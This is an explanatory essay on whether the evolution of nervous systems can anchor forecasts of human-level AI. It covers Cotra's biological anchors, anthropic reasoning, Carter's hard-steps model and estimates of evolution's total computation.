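# Evolutionary history as a reference class for AI capability timelines

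## What it means to forecast AI from evolution

Forecasting AI from evolution means using the history of life, especially of nervous systems, to estimate whether and when machines will match human intelligence, and which abilities they will acquire first. Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-like intelligence, so its record is an obvious place to look for a precedent. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the comparison in 1976, using an analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aeroplanes.

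Later writers turned the comparison with evolution from a source of encouragement into arguments and forecasts. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out as an argument with premises, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for weaknesses in those premises. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used estimates of biological computation to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra's median date was around 2050. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call Cotra's model the most influential of the forecasting models that start from computing power.

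### An odd reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the outcome of a new one. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the example of a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses clustered around two years, but the book took another eight. Kahneman had also asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He had still guessed about two years, because he did not connect what he knew of other teams with his own until he was asked.

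In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) turns this into a procedure. The forecaster finds a large enough set of comparable past projects, works out the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project within that spread. Flyvbjerg adds that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that past outcomes may not help predict one more extreme than any of them.

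With evolution, the procedure fails at the second step because we know of only one success, and a single case has no spread. We also don't know how many planets with life never produced a species with human-level intelligence, whereas Fox could say how many teams gave up.

The only species that evolved human-level intelligence is the forecaster's own. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live somewhere that it did, however rare such places are. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that humans evolved is weaker evidence than it looks that intelligence evolves easily.

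Other clever animals can't be added to the reference class as independent trials, because they share ancestors with us and with each other. Crows make tools from sticks and leaves, octopuses use tools too, and elephants can pass the mirror test. But the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, already had a primitive nervous system, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. Octopus intelligence is therefore some evidence about how hard it is for a worm's descendants to become tool users, but very little about how hard it was to evolve the first nerves. Shared ancestry can also be hard to see. Eyes developed in many lineages with very different anatomy, yet all of them depend on proteins called opsins and on some common regulatory genes that the ancestor already carried.

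AI also belongs to other reference classes that support different forecasts, and reference class forecasting does not determine which class is better. Chalmers describes the history of AI research as a long series of optimistic predictions, each followed by disappointment and reassessment. A forecaster in 2010 would have become more cautious by using those past predictions as the reference class, but more confident by using evolution.

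### Four inferences

People draw at least four conclusions from the evolutionary record: that human-level AI is possible, that it needs a certain amount of computation, that the last stage of progress toward it will be quick, and that abilities will arrive in a certain order. People often present these conclusions together, but they rest on different evidence.

Chalmers's argument concerns whether human-level AI is possible. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people probably can too, before long. So, barring disaster or a decision to stop, there will be human-level AI. The second premise rests on the idea that engineers, who can plan, ought to be faster than evolution, which cannot. The argument barely constrains the date, since Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries. He accepted the argument as a prima facie case, but in the same paper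 he called the extrapolation of hardware trends a poor guide because he thought the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. One can therefore accept the argument from evolution while giving no weight to hardware extrapolation.

The second inference supplies the number that a dated forecast needs. Cotra's report estimated, among other things, that all nervous systems since the first neurons have performed roughly 10^41 arithmetic operations, and it estimated when people could afford that much computation. Sarma and colleagues observe that such models assume, without demonstrating, that brain-equivalent computation leads to human-level ability. The essay *Biological Anchors*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that machines might use computation better than brains do, because designers can beat blind chance, or worse, because much of biology is still beyond human technology. The estimate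 could therefore be too high or too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejects the whole method but expects AI sooner than Cotra's dates. He thinks human-level AI is possible, but that the amount of computation biology used is no help in forecasting it.

Evolution is also used to predict how abruptly AI will improve. Our ancestors of a few million years ago are usually thought to have been about as capable as chimpanzees. Because language, art and science followed in a geologically short time, some people infer that AI may also go from unimpressive to dominant abruptly, as *My thoughts on takeoff speeds* summarises. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagrees, in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. Christiano argues that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture,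 so it is no surprise if simple changes to a chimpanzee would bring large gains in all of them. If that is right, the jump reflects a change in what evolution was selecting for, and it gives little reason to expect a jump in systems that people select for usefulness throughout. This argument is about the speed of progress, so it does not change the estimate of total computation.

The fourth inference is about the order in which abilities appear. Animals could see, move and find food for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could do algebra, and a forecaster might expect machines to develop in the same order. Chess programs are an early counterexample. They outplay every human at a game that only humans play, and Shulman and Bostrom note that their algorithms do not adapt easily to other tasks. Sarma and colleagues allow that AI may stay "jagged", exceptional in some domains while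 it struggles in others. But if machines acquire some abilities in a different order from animals, that is not evidence that they will fail to acquire the rest.

Possibility is the hardest of the four to reject on its own. Suppose Earth was so lucky that, as in one scenario from Shulman and Bostrom, only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence. Evolution's success would then give engineers no reason for confidence. The pace from ape to human and the order in which abilities appeared would still describe what happens after the luck, and measurements of a living brain would still show how much computation a finished mind uses. But the estimate of evolution's total computation would be a less reliable guide, because a search without the luck could need vastly more computation than Earth's did. Chalmers also argues for possibility without relying on evolution, on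 the grounds that the brain is a machine and a close enough simulation of it would be an AI.

### The record in outline

| Event | Approximate date | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| First neurons | 600 to 700 million years ago | Very uncertain; soft tissue seldom fossilises, and estimates from DNA differ widely |
| First vertebrates | 520 million years ago | Fossils set a minimum age; the true origin may be earlier |
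| First mammals | 200 to 225 million years ago | Depends on where one draws the line between mammals and their forerunners |
| First primates | 56 to 80 million years ago | Uncertain; DNA gives older dates than undisputed fossils do |
| Split between the human and chimpanzee lines | 6 to 7 million years ago | Uncertain; estimates run from about 5 to 10 million |
| Roughly threefold growth of the hominin brain | Mostly the last 2 to 3 million years | Skulls give good volumes; the pace is in dispute |
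| Writing | About 5,300 years ago | Firm to within a few centuries |

The brains of hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, grew from about 450 cubic centimetres to about 1,350. The first row matters most for estimating evolution's computation, but it is also the least certain. Shulman and Bostrom say only that nervous systems are less than a billion years old. They also assume that nervous systems evolved once, but some biologists now suspect that comb jellies, a group of gelatinous sea animals, evolved theirs separately.

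Neurons have existed for 650 million years. The separate human line covers the last one per cent of that time, and writing covers less than one part in a hundred thousand. Writing does not really belong in the same series as the other rows, since people had brains of modern size for some 200,000 years before anyone wrote. It arose mostly through culture, in brains that had already evolved.

### Neurons, operations and orders of magnitude

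A neuron is a cell that receives and passes on electrical and chemical signals. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a honeybee brain has just under a million. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another, and the human brain has an estimated 10^14 to 10^15 of them.

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The Japanese K computer, the fastest in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. *Biological Anchors* puts the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s, with wide uncertainty. FLOP/s is easy to confuse with FLOP, which counts total operations. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs nearly 10^20 FLOP in a day.

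An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The human brain has almost five orders of magnitude more neurons than a bee's, and the K computer was one order of magnitude faster than the human brain on that estimate. Despite its speed, the K computer was not intelligent, because nobody had a program for it that did what a brain does.

Training finds such a program, and it takes far more computation than running the result. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Producing one word-fragment of text with it takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, so training took as much computation as writing some 900 billion fragments. The brain's 10^15 FLOP/s corresponds to running the program, while the work of evolution, or of a childhood, corresponds to training.

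Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, or one order of magnitude every 15 to 20 months. While that pace lasts, a biological estimate that is wrong by one order of magnitude shifts a forecast by less than two years. An error of ten orders of magnitude shifts it by 13 to 17 years, if the pace lasts that long.

### Natural selection and the training of a neural network

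Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes as large numbers of simple connected units with adjustable parameters. Training starts with roughly random parameters. The network produces an output, and a program measures the error, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce it, and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. This cycle repeats many times. The method is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the list of directions in which to change the parameters.

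Natural selection also makes small changes and keeps what works. Neither process follows a plan of the finished design, and both can start before anyone understands how intelligence works, but they are less alike in other ways.

| | Natural selection | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Blind variation, guided by results | No plan of the design, guided by results |
| What a trial reveals | Whether an organism leaves descendants | A gradient: how to improve every parameter at once |
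| Candidates | Vast populations; some 10^19 insects are alive today | Usually one network, revised step by step |
| Goal | Reproduction, which favours intelligence only where it repays its costs | A score that developers choose, such as accuracy in predicting the next word |
| Material | The physical world and other organisms | Largely text, images and other data that people made |

Training should be more efficient than evolution because it uses gradients and a chosen goal. Shulman and Bostrom list ways in which natural selection is wasteful as a search for intelligence: mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and much of the selection pressure comes from contests between parasites and immune systems. A bigger brain also uses more energy and may take longer to mature, so selection will often eliminate an improvement that an engineer would keep.

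Training only partly resembles evolution. It starts from almost nothing and ends with a working design, as evolution does, but it adjusts the connections of a single individual, as a childhood does. Forecasters who disagree about whether evolution or childhood is the better comparison reach very different estimates of the computation required.

Human-made data further complicates the comparison with evolution, because a network trained on the internet learns from text written by people whose brains had already evolved. It can pick up the patterns of a legal argument without the history that led animals to speech. Erden points out that an enormous corpus of language already existed, and doubts that a comparable record of physical action will exist soon. On that view, the order in which machines acquire abilities depends a good deal on what people happened to write down.

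## Deciding what evolution's success proves

Moravec thought that the existence of evolved intelligence should give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". Chalmers's argument rests almost entirely on the premise that if evolution could produce human intelligence, people probably can before long. Shulman and Bostrom break that premise into smaller claims. In their version the argument runs:

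1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

"Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the "hard" case, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution needs extraordinary luck to find one.

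Shulman and Bostrom accept the first claim and are willing to grant the last. The move from evolution to engineers depends on optimism about human research, which needs evidence from outside evolution. Someone optimistic enough wouldn't need the argument, because they would expect programmers to solve even problems that defeat blind search. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, give some basis for optimism. They list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are harder for evolution than for a modern civilisation, which has theory and foresight. On this view, the effort evolution needed to produce intelligence is an upper limit, and engineers should need much less.

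A second version of the argument does not rely on engineers' ingenuity. With fast enough computers, engineers could run an evolutionary search that repeats what natural selection did. They would need to know how much searching natural selection did. The search must also have been non-hard, because otherwise they might have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success.

Both versions therefore depend on the claim that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and our existence is poor evidence for that claim. Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which also evolved on Earth. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it here, so finding it suggests that it is fairly easy to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence because of the observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, everyone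 who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it evolved.

### Two ways to reason about being here

How much our existence proves depends on an unsettled question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom compare two answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some set of actual observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence should also make you favour, other things equal, hypotheses on which many observers exist.

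They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under SSA, you started with even odds. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so you now give heads a probability of 100/101. Under SIA, you started out thinking tails was a hundred times more likely, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number cancels that advantage and leaves you at even odds.

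Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence is not evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because all evolved observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it was easy or hard. The evolution of sonar can still be evidence under SSA. If the rival hypotheses are that sonar evolves on 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 100.

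SIA gives a very different result. If intelligence is easy, there are roughly 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there are if it is hard, and SIA multiplies the odds that it is easy by the same factor. Someone's other evidence might make hard intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable than easy intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that, under SIA, this person should still be willing to risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting that intelligence is not hard.

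Even the self-indication assumption (SIA) doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and we see no aliens. If intelligence arose quickly and everywhere, few observers would arrive so late, and earlier civilisations might have settled the Earth before us. SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with it arising on only one planet in 10^1000.

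A forecaster who accepts SIA can more or less stop here, but must also accept an extreme consequence. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a small probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom understand why people object to drawing such strong conclusions from almost no data. Burock (2025) rejects the framing altogether, arguing in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that nothing in this kind of inference is special to observers, and that it obscures a general problem of uncertain selection which established probabilistic methods already cover.

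### Clever animals outside the human line

A forecaster who doesn't assume SIA needs evidence undistorted by the selection effect. Our existence guarantees that every ingredient of human intelligence evolved at least once, among our own ancestors, but not that any of them evolved twice. An ability that also appears in a lineage that split from ours before the ability existed therefore provides such evidence, as sonar does.

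Octopuses are the case most distantly related to humans. They have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, communicate visually, and use tools. Crows and ravens last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

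These animals count against any theory in which learning, memory or tool use was the great obstacle to evolving intelligence, at least once simple nerves existed. Shulman and Bostrom treat the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve as the sum of the probabilities of each particular way it could be hard, so ruling out some of those ways lowers the total.

The luck could still have come earlier, in the common ancestor. It already had nerves, and it may have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible, just as it had the proteins on which all eyes now depend. Shulman suggests a brain architecture that happens to extend well. This would matter much more to AI than a lucky orbit or geology, because engineers have to find an architecture but don't have to reproduce the Earth.

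The difficult step could also lie later. No other living animal has human-level intelligence, and the algorithms in an octopus's or a crow's brain might not scale up to it. But the absence of a second human-level species is only weak evidence that the final stage was difficult. The first species to reach that level tends to take over the niche and wipe out its competitors, so most civilisations would find themselves alone even if other species could easily have followed.

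Shulman is left with three possibilities. Intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a flatworm-like ancestor. There may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and people. Or our distant ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain, which we observe only because observers come from such ancestors. We cannot distinguish these possibilities by comparing animals, but knowing when things evolved helps somewhat.

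### Unlikely steps against a deadline

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took about as long to evolve as the whole period for which the Sun could support life. He saw no reason for these two timescales to be similar. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than stars age, we should expect to live on a younger planet. If it usually takes much longer, it will evolve on only a few planets while they are habitable, and probably late in that period. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer, because its evolution includes one or more "hard steps", which are transitions so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable.

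Suppose intelligence needs n hard steps, which must happen in a fixed order within a habitable window of length T. Once one step has happened, the next has a small constant chance per year, with λ1 for the first step, λ2 for the second and so on. Because these chances are tiny, the probability that the steps fall on any particular set of dates is close to the product λ1 × λ2 × … × λn, so every ordered set of dates within the window is about equally likely.

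On the rare planets that succeed, then, the dates behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, which by symmetry all have the same average length, T/(n + 1). The last piece is the time between the arrival of intelligence and the end of the window. The λs don't affect this timing, but they still determine how many planets succeed: the chance of completing all the steps is λ1 × λ2 × … × λn × T^n/n!.

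The economist Robin Hanson explains the same result with locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You hear only about the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, the two easy locks take about their usual time, but each of the other three takes an average of 0.2 to 0.3 hours. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long as the other hard locks. We can therefore use the dates to estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

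If the Earth's window is 5.5 billion years long and 1.1 billion years remain before the Sun makes the planet too hot, four fifths of the window has passed. Intelligence arrives this early or earlier only if all n points fall in the first four fifths of the line, which has a probability of 0.8^n.

| Number of hard steps | Average gap between them | Chance of arriving with at least 1.1 billion years left |
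|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 billion years | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 690 million years | 21% |
| 20 | 260 million years | 1% |
| 100 | 54 million years | 2 in 10 billion |

Four steps fit best in the sense that the average gap equals the time remaining, but anything from one to seven is quite compatible with the dates, while a hundred is not. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) used a window of about 6 billion years and arrived at four to eight steps. The six suggested steps are, in order, the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans. Carter warned against taking the fit too seriously, because the random scatter is about as large as the gaps. The answer also depends heavily on the window. In 1983, when 5 billion years seemed to be left, Carter proposed only one or two steps.

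For AI, the useful result is the upper limit on the number of hard steps. The timing of evolutionary events makes it very unlikely that the human brain needed hundreds of separate strokes of luck, each of which engineers would have to reproduce. It also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lines split 6 million years ago, because two hard steps rarely fall so close together.

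Some exceptions would not show up in the dates. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that cannot be extended to human-level intelligence, and that whichever form comes first shuts out the rest. Few planets would then produce human-level intelligence, yet those that did would have an ordinary timetable. Disasters that undo a step also complicate the inference, and Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend Carter's model to include them in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that ignoring such disasters makes the estimated number of hard steps too low, though they think the error is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

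### Was there a hard step on the way from apes to humans?

There could still have been one hard step since the chimpanzee split, and that step would matter most to AI. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, the forecaster Ege Erdil argues that the change from apes to humans happened too fast to have been a hard step. It took only a few million years, whereas hard steps should take hundreds of millions of years each.

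*Computation complexity of AGI design*, another forum post, defends the opposite view. It conjectures that designing a general intelligence from scratch is computationally intractable, and that evolution succeeded only through luck, which any intelligent observers would necessarily find in their own past. In this account, intelligence has an "easy" part, which ordinary selection can improve, and a "hard" part, which appeared by chance in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. Selection then rapidly adapted the easy part to use the hard part. Engineers would have to copy the hard part from human brains.

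The speed of human evolution doesn't settle this, because the model predicts a long wait before a hard step but allows rapid change afterwards. The wait starts when the prerequisites are in place. If the step needed something that only apes of the last few million years had, the wait was short and the step was probably not hard. If any mammal with grasping hands could have taken it, the wait may have lasted 100 million years, which is the post's figure for the age of hands. That is not obviously too short for a hard step, compared with the billion or so years that remain.

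But the post offers little evidence for a hard part, mainly an analogy between general intelligence and problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. One respondent points out that even such problems can be easy in all but very large cases, and the author accepts that human-level intelligence might be feasible for the same reason. The dates are consistent with a hard part but aren't evidence for one.

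### The case against hard steps

Geologists and biologists have said less about Carter's model than physicists and economists have. Mills, Macalady and colleagues set out to correct that in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, February 2025). They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. People regard these as improbable largely because each seems to have happened once, but Mills and colleagues offer other reasons why an event might look unique.

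Some innovations may have evolved more than once without leaving a trace of the repeats. The ancestor of plants and algae turned a captured bacterium into a permanent light-harvesting organ. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing independently around 100 million years ago, though biologists long believed it had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, any fossils they left would not have revealed a second origin.

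In other cases the first success may have prevented a second. Early oxygen-producing bacteria could have outcompeted any rival that was still perfecting its own chemistry, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. The same could apply to humans if we drove other clever hominins to extinction.

This still leaves Carter's puzzle of why we arrived so late. Mills and colleagues answer that the environment could not have supported us much earlier. Judging from the highest settlements, people cannot live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen. Oxygen stabilised near its present level only 400 to 420 million years ago, so the atmosphere has suited humans for about the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. Animals and cells with nuclei need far less oxygen, but they too could not evolve until some was available. On this account,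 the environment became suitable for each in turn, and evolution needed no special luck to produce them.

In a reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson granted that any one of the major transitions might have waited for the right environment, but objected that this doesn't explain the pattern in their timing. The gaps between the transitions are roughly equal and roughly match the time the Earth has left, as the hard-steps model predicts. If oxygen and geology set the dates, Hanson argues, this pattern is just a remarkable coincidence. The environmental explanation also has to account for why the universe looks empty, because if every step on Earth was likely, technological life should be common unless some enormous barrier lies ahead of us.

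The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues acknowledge the pattern, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years between their five candidates. But researchers already knew the evolutionary record when they chose those candidates, and even spacing was a criterion for some of the proposed lists. The model also has so much random scatter that a handful of dates can do little to confirm it. The empty universe is harder to dismiss as evidence, but it concerns the whole route to a civilisation that spreads between stars, and the barrier may have nothing to do with brains.

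In Carter's own model, the estimated number of hard steps also depends on when the air became breathable. If outside forces kept it unbreathable until the last billion years, the window in which intelligence could evolve was only about 2 billion years long, and we are about halfway through it. Carter calculated in 2007 that this would reduce the number of hard steps to one or two. He preferred the longer window because life itself produced the oxygen, possibly as a result of one of the hard steps.

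Mills and colleagues propose to test the hard-steps model with telescopes and do not claim to have refuted it. If they are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Even that result would be better evidence about how easily oxygen-producing bacteria evolve than about how easily brains do.

### Correcting an estimate of computation for luck

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collect proposed corrections to Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP for evolution's computation. They report Erdil's estimate that allowing for evolution's luck could raise the figure by as much as six orders of magnitude, to 10^47. At the recent pace of growth in training computation, an increase that large would take another seven and a half to ten years.

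If one planet in 10^20 produces intelligence, an engineer might expect to repeat evolution 10^20 times, which would add twenty orders of magnitude to the computation required. John Schulman objected, in a reply to Erdil's question, that many independent searches are much less useful than one long search with the same total computation. A long search can build on what it has already found instead of starting again.

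Erdil realised that the hard-steps model puts a number on this. The chance of completing N hard steps grows as the Nth power of the time available. To make success 10^20 times likelier, one therefore needs only 10^(20/N) times as much time, and the correction is 20/N orders of magnitude:

- with one hard step, twenty orders of magnitude
- with three, between six and seven
- with six, between three and four
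- with ten, two.

Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's plausible range as 3 to 12 steps, so "up to six" is roughly the bottom of that range. Oddly, a given amount of luck requires a smaller correction if there were more hard steps, because extra time helps with all of them at once.

The 20 in the formula comes from Hanson's separate argument about aliens. We see no civilisations spreading across the sky, and Hanson estimates from this that such civilisations start about a billion light years apart. A region of that size contains about 10^20 planets. Someone who thinks that most civilisations never spread, or that intelligence is much rarer than Hanson supposes, would use a different number. Erdil worries that in an infinite universe the odds against intelligence could be arbitrarily long, and our existence would then put no limit on the correction.

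The division by N also assumes that the steps were about equally unlikely. If one step accounts for nearly all the improbability, a search has to last long enough for that step, and having easier steps as well hardly helps. With odds of 10^20 to one, the correction could then approach twenty orders of magnitude even if N is ten. Nobody can rule this out from the dates because, as in Hanson's lock example, a lock that should take a million years looks the same as one that should take ten hours. For a given N and amount of luck, Erdil's figure is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum.

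Running an evolutionary search for longer does not help if it has settled into a dead end, such as a type of nervous system that cannot be extended. Engineers would have to start again, and if only one attempt in a million succeeds, that alone adds six orders of magnitude to the compute required. They could avoid much of this by abandoning failed attempts early, which evolution has no way to do.

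Evolution's luck matters to an AI forecast only if it concerned something that engineers still have to find. Engineers already have computers and do not need to evolve cells, so the forecast needs no correction for hard steps that came before the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt note that, on Hanson's model, it also needs no correction if everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, because the last hard step should have happened about 300 million years ago on average. But that is only an average, and the argument fails in the case that *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes, where the last hard step was recent and produced the part of the brain that engineers most need.

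Shulman and Bostrom cautiously favour the feasibility argument. They think SIA supports it strongly and SSA perhaps moderately, mainly because so many animals evolved intelligence independently once they had nerves and because few hard steps can be recent. Their conclusion concerns whether engineers are likely to succeed, and it leaves the size of the correction open. A forecaster who uses evolution's computation as an upper limit has to assume that no very unlikely step lies between the first neurons and humans.

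## Counting the computation that evolution used

Even if evolution needed no such luck, a forecaster who wants an upper limit still has to estimate how much computation it used. The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). A biological anchor is a quantity from biology used as a first guess at the computation needed to train transformative AI. Cotra's evolution anchor, the largest of several, is the computation done by all nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans. Using it means assuming that engineers search for intelligence about as efficiently as natural selection did, starting from something as primitive as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells.

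### A sum made mostly of worms

Cotra multiplies three quantities:

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 10^16 seconds | Nearly all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals split from other complex life, some 600 million years ago |
| Animals alive at any moment | 10^21 | Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive today |
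| Computation per animal | 10^4 FLOP/s | The much-studied nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses |

All the worms together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, and over 10^16 seconds that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra rounds loosely. Six hundred million years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, and the figure of about a billion years that Cotra uses a few lines later is 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. These figures would give 2 × 10^41 or 3 × 10^41, at most half an order of magnitude above 10^41. The difference hardly matters, because the number of worms alone is uncertain by two orders of magnitude.

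Worms count for more than people because humans have been numerous only very recently, while animals with tiny nervous systems were probably abundant throughout the period the anchor covers. Today, seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But Shulman and Bostrom put the population before agriculture at under ten million, which would have performed about 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. Over 200,000 years, that adds less than 10^35 FLOP, under a millionth of the anchor.

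*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls every animal other than nematodes a rounding error. That is true of humans but may not be true of insects. If each of the 10^19 living insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, together they would have 10^24, against about 3 × 10^23 for nematodes. Cotra's figure implies roughly 30 FLOP/s per nematode neuron, and at that rate insects would do three times as much computation as nematodes. Shulman and Bostrom chose the fruit fly as a high estimate, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. In that case, insects would add about a tenth to the nematodes' computation. Either way, the total stays within an order of magnitude of 10^41.

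### An earlier estimate, and a much wider one

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar count eight years before. They took the 10^24 insect neurons, added an order of magnitude for all other animals, and assumed that this many neurons had been active for a billion years. They did not settle on a cost for simulating one neuron, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's electrical and chemical detail matters to intelligence. Their options lead to very different totals:

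| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Models groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple individual neurons | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 |
| Each neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The paper estimates that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to repeat evolution's computation in one year. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because the paper's own inputs give 10^34. With that corrected, Cotra's anchor is just below the range.

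Nearly all of the ten orders of magnitude between the top and bottom rows come from uncertainty about neurons rather than about the history of life. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 assumes that matching a synapse takes about one arithmetic operation per second. If it takes a thousand, the anchor rises to 10^44, even with the same estimate of how many animals lived.

### Simulating a world as well as brains

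In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2022) objects that neurons fire in response to an animal's surroundings, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate those surroundings too. The Go-playing program AlphaGo similarly needed a simulated board as well as a neural network. Sempere was unsure how much computation this would add. A world like that of the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s to run, but a whole planet with a detailed atmosphere might be beyond any existing supercomputer.

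Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals from these examples. Running Minecraft's recommended hardware for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a computer built to simulate the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible beside 10^41. But the first total is for a single Minecraft world shared by 10^21 animals, and the second is for a simulation of a planet's weather that includes no food.

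If a forecaster used as much computation to simulate the environment as to simulate neurons, the evolution anchor would only double. That would allow 10^25 FLOP/s for the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres of surface, enough to run one Minecraft world for every 25 square metres, which seems generous for a mammal. If every worm needed its own Minecraft world, however, the total would be about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Simulating the environment could therefore add almost nothing to the anchor or nearly eight orders of magnitude, depending on how finely a worm's surroundings have to be modelled.

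The blogger Meandering Moose argues in *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* that Cotra's bound may be vastly too low. Evolution works by changing DNA, so a true upper bound would have to include the computation needed to simulate molecules. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the calculation, which starts with ten billion people of 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million for the rest of life and its environment, and allows one operation per atom per second. The total is 10^60 FLOP. They think one operation per atom per second is far too few, and they see no reason for the factor of a million.

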